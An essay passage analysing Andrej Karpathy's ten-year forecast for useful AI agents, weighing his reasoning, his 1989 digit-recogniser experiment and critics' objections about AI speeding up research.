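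Karpathy gave no model, probability or margin of error, and he didn't say what he was averaging. Very different forecasts can average ten years. Someone who thinks 4, 6 and 20 years are equally likely will see a two-in-three chance of working agents within six years, while someone who is sure the answer lies between 9 and 11 years will see almost no chance of that. An hour later, Karpathy did mention having "a very wide distribution", but he was talking about the size of future models.

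The experience he drew on may also have been lopsided. When Patel asked how people in the field had been too pessimistic or too optimistic at each breakthrough, Karpathy gave examples of people starting on agents too soon. He recalled only later that he had also been surprised in the other direction, when a little training on conversations turned an autocomplete program into an assistant. A forecaster who remembered more surprises of that kind might have averaged out at less than ten years.

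### The next ten years as a repeat of the last ten

Patel also asked whether AI in ten years would still use something like a transformer. Karpathy said he liked to think in terms of "translation invariance in time". An image recogniser with translation invariance can find a cat in any part of a picture. Applied to time, the idea is that AI will change about as much in the next decade as in the last. In 2015 the transformer did not exist, and researchers mostly used convolutional networks, which work well for images. But they were already training large neural networks by repeatedly adjusting the weights. He guessed that in 2035 researchers would still train networks this way, but the networks would be much bigger and have a somewhat different design.

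He was answering a question about the design of networks, and he didn't use the idea to justify his date for agents. It would not have been enough to justify it, because it estimates how fast the field moves but not how much progress a working agent requires. Between 2015 and 2025 the field went from programs that labelled photographs to Claude Code. Another change that large could easily produce an agent worth hiring, perhaps years before the decade is over.

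Karpathy also said that "seismic shifts" had transformed the field two or three times in his career, with almost surprising regularity. That is one every five to seven and a half years, so the next decade should bring one or two more. But when Patel later suggested that Karpathy wasn't expecting any giant paradigm shifts, Karpathy mostly agreed. Whether another shift comes affects the forecast, because one as big as the arrival of language models might remove several of the agents' faults at once.

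### A digit recogniser from 1989

Karpathy's evidence for steady progress came from an experiment he had written up in 2022. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. It had about 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 tiny images. Karpathy rebuilt the network. Training it took about 90 seconds on his laptop, compared with three days on LeCun's workstation. He then added methods invented in the following 33 years to see how much they would have helped.

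The original images are probably lost, so he made similar ones from a later collection. In the table, each row after the second keeps the changes from the row above and adds another.

| Version of the network | Unseen digits misread |
|---|---|
| LeCun's original | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's reproduction | 4.09% |
| A newer way of scoring errors during training | 4.38% |
| A newer way of adjusting the weights | 3.59% |
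| Slightly shifted copies of the images, longer training | 2.19% |
| Dropout and a simpler rule for each unit's output | 1.59% |
| About seven times as many images | 1.25% |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. Together, the newer methods cut the errors by about 60 per cent, from 82 to 32 out of 2,007 digits, using only the original images. More data then removed about a fifth of the remaining errors, but Karpathy thought that going much further would take a larger network and more computing. He told Patel he had been shocked to find that "everything needs to improve across the board".

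The experiment probably understates what better methods have achieved. Karpathy noted in his write-up that many inventions since 1989 mostly help much larger networks, so they would not have helped a network with fewer than 10,000 weights.

Mowshowitz disputed the idea that every component has to improve. He imagined keeping one factor, such as the architecture, at the level of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model) while applying modern techniques and budgets to everything else. He thought progress would be less efficient, but that enough effort elsewhere could work around any one weakness. Karpathy's own figures support this, since errors still fell by a third, to 2.74 per cent, when he kept the 1989 methods and only added data.

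Karpathy also tried out the equal-change assumption in the 2022 write-up. He supposed that the lessons of the previous 33 years would hold for the next 33, and concluded that the networks of 2055 would be basically the same as those of 2022, only perhaps ten million times larger. That prediction looks sound so far. He also wrote that people in 2055 would no longer train a network for each task, but would ask a giant one in English. ChatGPT came out that November, and millions of people were soon doing that, though he was extending a trend he could already see in the GPT models and never said that people would have to wait until 2055. Still, the example shows that the method can predict what will change fairly well and be of little help in predicting when.

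### Small gains and missing advances

Karpathy expected data, chips, the software for running the chips and algorithms all to improve, with none dominating. "Everything plus 20%," he told Patel. He didn't say what the 20 per cent measured or how long it would take. If five components each improve by 20 per cent and the gains multiply, the total gain is about 2.5 times. If this happens every year, it compounds to roughly 9,000 times in a decade, but if it takes the whole decade, the gain is only 2.5 times. The phrase therefore doesn't help in choosing between five years and twenty.

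A different calculation gives about ten years, though Karpathy never made it. He thought LLMs needed three to five more major changes to their algorithms. He also said that instruction tuning, the training that turned autocomplete into assistants, had taken two to three years of work. If each change took that long, the total would be between 6 years (three changes at two years each) and 15 years (five at three years each), and ten is close to the middle of that range.

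This works only if researchers finish one advance before starting the next, which is not how the field operates. Five advances at two and a half years each would take twelve and a half years if done one after another, seven and a half if done two at a time, and two and a half if all done at once. The ideas Karpathy mentioned don't obviously depend on one another, so separate teams could work on them at the same time. One was the sleep phase, in which a model trains on what it has experienced. Another was to have one LLM set harder and harder problems for a second LLM to solve, much as AlphaGo got better at the board game Go by playing against itself.

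Progress could also be slower than this. The calculation includes no time for dead ends, and by Karpathy's account much of the field spent two to four years on one, training networks to play games.

### The follow-up post

Karpathy explained his timeline in a post on X after the interview. He said AI had made huge progress but plenty of work remained, including integration, sensors and actuators for the physical world, societal work, safety and security, and more research. An actuator turns a signal into movement, like the motor in a robot's arm.

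This is a bigger job than the one he had described to Patel, since an agent that matches invoices doesn't need an actuator, but the estimate was still ten years. Ten years could be right for both only if the physical work added almost no time, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that bits are a million times easier than anything physical.

Some items on the list also have little to do with better models. Societal work presumably includes the laws and insurance that Karpathy expected to slow agents down, and a better training method won't make parliaments pass laws faster.

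In the same post he compared his timelines with those he heard at AI parties in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) quotes him as calling his own "five to ten times pessimistic". Since his was ten years, the other guests must have expected AGI in one to two. Mowshowitz told his readers to do this sum, and remarked that the parties must be crazy. Like the phrase "the decade of agents", the ten-year figure seems to have been partly a correction to the people around him. They may well have needed correcting, but that doesn't show how far off they were, and the right answer could have been four years.

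### The same ten years in 2023

Ten years was not a new figure for Karpathy. In July 2026 the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn published *Karpathy最新Agent观点* ("Karpathy's latest views on agents"), which reported him as saying that agents are easy to imagine and demonstrate, but that developers should be ready to work on them for ten years. Anyone who read it that month would have thought he had repeated his forecast after changing his mind about coding agents.

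But the talk it describes is three years older. The AI Daily Brief's *OpenAI Leader Says "Work on AI Agents!"* (2023), a newsletter dated 26 June, reports the same ten-year remark from a speech at an AGI House hackathon. Video Highlight's *Andrej Karpathy on Why you should work on AI AGENTS!* summarises a video of the talk and matches the Chinese article, from his early work on web agents to his advice about neuroscience. The content also fits 2023, since Karpathy told his audience that OpenAI had no secret lead in agents and that independent developers were ahead of the big laboratories, whereas by July 2026 he was working for Anthropic, which makes Claude Code.

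In that talk he used the brain as a checklist for what agents still needed. They should be able to plan ahead, reflect on what they had done, and draw on something like a hippocampus, the part of the brain that helps form and retrieve memories. In October 2025 he went through a similar list with Patel. He thought the written reasoning of newer models was a bit like the work of the prefrontal cortex, so that part perhaps deserved a small tick, but he asked where the hippocampus was.

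By his own reckoning, the field had made some progress on the list in 28 months, but he still thought the job would take ten years. If the work had kept to his first estimate, about seven years and eight months would have been left. He may have raised his standard, since the 2023 talk was about a product that works and the interview was about something like an employee. Or perhaps "ten years" is how he describes a long, hard project. In the 2023 talk he also gave ten years as the time it takes to turn a self-driving demonstration into a product. He first gave the figure more than two years before he gave Patel his list of faults, so he is unlikely to have reached it by estimating how long each fault would take to fix.

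He used the figure again on 23 January 2025, the day OpenAI released Operator. According to the consultancy Global Advisors, he wrote on X, "I think 2025-2035 is the decade of agents". He looked forward to people setting up organisations of Operators for long tasks, such as running a company. That is far beyond what an intern does, so if he was describing the end of the decade, the first agent worth hiring as an intern should come well before 2035.

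### AI that speeds up AI research

Mowshowitz objected mainly to the assumption that the next ten years would bring about as much change as the last ten. He argued that AI was already speeding up AI research substantially and would do so more as it improved, and that companies kept finding new ways to spend money on it. He wrote, "It seems rather crazy to expect 2025 → 2035 to be similar to 2015 → 2025."

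He also pointed to all of history, in which the gaps between major steps shrink from billions of years before multicellular life to a few years between the first useful language models and GPT-5. This is less convincing than his point about research. People remember recent events in more detail and count more of them as milestones, so almost any such list will seem to speed up towards the present.

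Even a modest speed-up in research would shorten the forecast considerably. The next table shows how long ten years of work at the 2025 pace would take if research sped up steadily.

| Yearly rise in research speed | Time to finish the work |
|---|---|
| None | 10 years |
| 10% | 7 years |
| 20% | 5.7 years |
| 50% | 4 years |

Karpathy agreed that AI helps engineers build better AI, but he called this "business as usual" because he grouped coding agents with earlier tools such as compilers and Google Search. If he is right, the pace of the last decade already includes this sort of help, and working agents would arrive sooner only if the speed-up were larger than usual.

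He made the same argument about the economy. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in economic growth figures and couldn't find it, because each had spread so gradually. He expected AI to do the same, leaving growth at about 2 per cent a year. Patel replied that an AI able to replace a person would itself be labour, like billions of extra workers, and that the Industrial Revolution had raised growth from about 0.2 per cent to 2. Karpathy was suspicious of records from before that time, but said he was "pretty willing to be convinced one way or another". In any case, growth statistics are a poor guide to when agents will be worth hiring, since people found the iPhone worth buying even though, by his own account, it had no visible effect on growth.

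By March 2026 his view of these tools had changed in at least one respect. When critics compared his autoresearch system with older software for designing networks automatically, he replied that the older software was "totally useless by comparison". According to Fortune, he stressed that his system used an actual LLM, which could write any code it liked and learn from earlier experiments. This makes it harder to treat such agents as just another tool like compilers and search engines. Two months later he took the job at Anthropic to speed up research with Claude, a move that makes most sense if Mowshowitz is at least partly right.

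### Opinions since the interview

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, found himself "nodding along" with Karpathy. Lee had just been to a conference in Berkeley where many people expected AGI to arrive soon and transform society. He also disagreed with Ed Zitron, a critic who expects OpenAI to collapse within a few years because its models cost too much to run. Lee thinks that AI will keep improving and that the industry will probably make money, but that human-level intelligence is not close. His agreement lends some support to Karpathy's general outlook but little to the ten-year estimate, because someone who expected a wait of six or twenty years could also have agreed.

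Expert opinion has since moved back and forth. Wiblin (2026) had recorded a video explaining why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before, but by the time he published it, opinion had already shifted the other way. In a new review, recorded on 3 July 2026, he examined seven pieces of evidence for faster progress and found them impressive but less decisive than they first looked, because models still struggled with complicated real-world work. Researchers were trying to measure this weakness with simulated vending machines, and with a real café and shop where AI managers dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin counts the gap between tidy and messy tasks among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

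These swings are a reason to be wary of forecasts based on an experienced person's general feel for the field, as Karpathy's clearly was. After 15 years of watching predictions, he did not foresee that his opinion of coding agents would reverse within two months.

He has often talked about agents since then. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted him as being in a "state of psychosis" about what might be possible. He had set up an agent called Dobby the House Elf to control his home's lights, heating, security and pool. In June, in a comment on Claude Fable 5 that Willison quotes, he wrote that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap" and that his own demand for it was growing. Both times he was describing what agents could already do for him. He didn't give a new date for an agent he would hire, or withdraw the old one, in either case. His ten-year estimate is therefore best quoted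 with its date, October 2025, and not as his present view.
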